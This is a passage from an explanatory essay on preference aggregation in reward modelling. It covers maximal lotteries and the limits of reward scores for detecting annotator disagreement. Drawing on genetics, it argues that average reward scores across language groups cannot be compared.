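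A developer could instead vary the response at random. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, mixtures of responses that no other mixture beats on average. This method handles circular majorities. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each response loses to another by two to one, and the lottery gives each a third of the probability. But it doesn't guarantee minorities a share, because it always selects A if 51% prefer A to every alternative. Users might also object to getting different advice on different days.

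Reward model scores are also poor indicators of when several views are needed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the score gap between two responses is about as large when annotators disagree over which is better as when they agree, even if the training data includes every annotator's label. To identify disagreement, a developer would have to keep the individual votes or train a model to predict it directly.

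### Average scores do not compare groups

Geneticists distrust differences in average polygenic scores between populations. Coop (2019), in *Reading tea leaves*, imagines an association study of tea drinking in Britain. Even if British people carried more of the alleles associated with tea drinking than the French, this would not show that genes explain why they drink more tea. The alleles might affect tea drinking only through British habits, or cultural differences might outweigh an opposite genetic difference.

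Starting in 2012, several studies of height made this error. They found higher polygenic scores in northern Europe than in southern Europe and took this as evidence of a genetic difference. The pattern did not replicate when researchers used effects estimated in the UK Biobank. The original estimates were biased by slight differences between populations. The bias was too small to matter for one variant but added up over many.

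Average reward scores are even less suitable than average polygenic scores for comparing groups, because only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt matter in training. If a reward model gives Hindi conversations an average score of 1 and English ones 3, this does not show that Hindi speakers get worse responses or are harder to please.

Rescaling the scores so that every group has the same average is risky because it can hide real differences. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* shows that a standard adjustment of this kind removes all group differences in a score for skin pigmentation, a trait that does differ between populations. Equalising reward scores across languages could likewise hide a real problem with the Hindi responses. Developers could check for one by asking Hindi speakers to compare those responses with better alternatives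 in Hindi.
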